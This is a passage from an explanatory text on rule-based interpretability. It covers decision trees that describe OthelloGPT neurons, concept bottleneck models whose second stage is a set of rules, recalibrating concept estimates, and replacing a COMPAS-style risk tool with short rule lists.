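Rules can also describe a single neuron, one of the units in a network's hidden layers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to OthelloGPT, a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. OthelloGPT is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, and has 25 million adjustable numbers. It was trained on sequences of random legal moves without being given the game's rules, and over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal.

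In Othello, a player may place a piece only where it traps opposing pieces in a line between it and another of the player's pieces. For example, a move to a square is legal if that square is empty, the next square along the diagonal holds an opposing piece, and the one after that holds the player's piece. If a neuron is active exactly when these three conditions hold, a rule that combines them describes it completely.

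The researchers gave the rule learners 320 yes-or-no facts about each position, describing what each square held, which move came last and which pieces it had flipped. They counted a neuron as "on" if its activity was more than 10% of its maximum. They trained decision trees, at most four tests deep, on 6,000 games to predict whether a neuron was on, and used RIPPER as a baseline.

The trees had higher F1 scores than RIPPER. Their conditions also matched the squares that each neuron responds to better than RIPPER's did, judging by the network's weights. The study plots these scores but doesn't list their values, and it doesn't explain why RIPPER did worse.

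Singh and colleagues also used trees to predict exactly how active each neuron was. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, a tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activity. The other neurons may take part in calculations that no short rule can describe, or they may need rules with more than four conditions.

A rule can predict a neuron's activity correctly even if the network hardly uses that neuron, so the researchers also replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with the trees' predictions. The network still predicted legal moves well. It did much worse when they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activity.

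In a more specific test, the researchers chose two patterns that make a square a legal move, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. For each of the 60 playable squares, they switched off the neurons whose rules matched one of these patterns. If the rules correctly describe what the neurons do, switching them off should mainly affect moves that are legal because of that pattern.

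| Effect on the move's predicted probability | Legal by the matching pattern | Legal by the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall, all 60 squares | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Fell below a tenth of its original value, 48 outer squares | 34% of positions | 8% of positions |
| Fell below a hundredth, 48 outer squares | 7.7% of positions | 0.8% of positions |

The results show that the network uses these neurons to recognise the patterns in their rules. This is better evidence of how the network works than a surrogate's fidelity, but it covers only part of the calculation. In about two thirds of the positions with the matching pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so the network must have other ways to recognise the pattern. Othello is also a favourable case because exact rules determine which moves are legal. Networks trained on photographs or ordinary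 text may have fewer neurons that short rules can describe.

### Rules about what a network detects

The experiments with birds and skin lesions described earlier used a *concept bottleneck model*. In such a model, a network estimates attributes that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and a second model predicts the class from these estimates alone. The second model is usually linear, but it can also be a set of rules.

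*What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* tested several rule learners in this position. On the bird images, FLARE and logistic regression had a macro-F1 of about 44, well ahead of RRL and the rule lists. LogicCBM, a rule-based method designed for concept bottleneck models, scored 38.5. On photographs of 717 kinds of scene, FLARE scored 12.4 and logistic regression 10.9. Weighted rules can therefore match the usual linear model for this step, but the study gives no evidence that rule lists like RIPPER's can.

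If the network gets a concept wrong, the rules that use that concept can be wrong too. If a rule has three conditions and the network is right about each concept 90% of the time, independently of the others, the network will get all three right for only 73% of images. The rule might, for example, identify a bird by its "red crown" when the crown is brown. Someone looking at the photograph can notice this mistake, which is an advantage over a network that gives no reason.

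Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez measured how much the quality of the estimates matters. They *recalibrated* the network's probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the birds given a 70% chance of having a red crown have one. The table gives accuracy before and after recalibration. FERL is the largest version of their tree with soft thresholds.

| Second model | 20 species, before | 20 species, after | 200 species, before | 200 species, after |
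|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERL | 77.7% | 86.3% | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| CART | 80.3% | 85.6% | 64.7% | 64.8% |
| Logistic regression | 88.4% | 88.5% | 70.4% | 70.7% |
| Logistic regression, as few concepts as FERL | 72.8% | 74.2% | 49.5% | 58.1% |

Recalibration helped FERL considerably but hardly changed the full logistic regression, probably because its weights already compensated for estimates that were consistently too high or too low. Logistic regression remained the most accurate, but only when it could use many concepts, which made its explanations longer. When limited to as few concepts as FERL, it did worse than FERL in all four tests. The choice of method mattered much less on a set of animal photographs, where every method was about 95% accurate.

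Another way to deal with wrong estimates is to train the second model on the network's estimates instead of the true concepts, so that it can learn to allow for the errors. On images of skin lesions, this raised FLARE's score from 35.1 to 45.4 but lowered RRL's from 36.7 to 28.1. Training on estimates can also make the rules misleading. If the network often mistakes a shadow for a certain kind of spot, a rule that mentions the spot may depend on the shadow instead.

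### Replacing, explaining or building on a network

For a table with meaningful columns, a designer can start by training rules or another readable model directly on the data. If this model is accurate enough, it can replace the network. Fidelity to the network then no longer matters, because people are reading the model that makes the decisions. Rules that imitate a network can also replace it if they do well when tested against real outcomes.

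Rudin argues that courts could replace COMPAS in this way, because a CORELS list with three rules is equally accurate. The list would also leave less room for clerical errors, because COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If each entry has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of COMPAS forms would contain at least one, compared with 3% of forms with only three entries, such as age, sex and number of prior offences.

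If the network is much more accurate or the designer cannot replace it, a surrogate rule set can summarise its answers. The designer should measure fidelity on new cases, separately for each class, and withhold the explanation whenever the rules and the network disagree. The designer should also test any reason that matters by changing the input and checking the network's answer.

For images, rules usually have to build on a network. A concept bottleneck model is suitable if people can name the relevant concepts and label enough examples, which for the bird data meant recording 112 attributes for every photograph. The final decision then follows from the rules, but the rules don't show how the network recognised each concept. The designer therefore has to test the network's accuracy on each concept as well as the accuracy of the final predictions.
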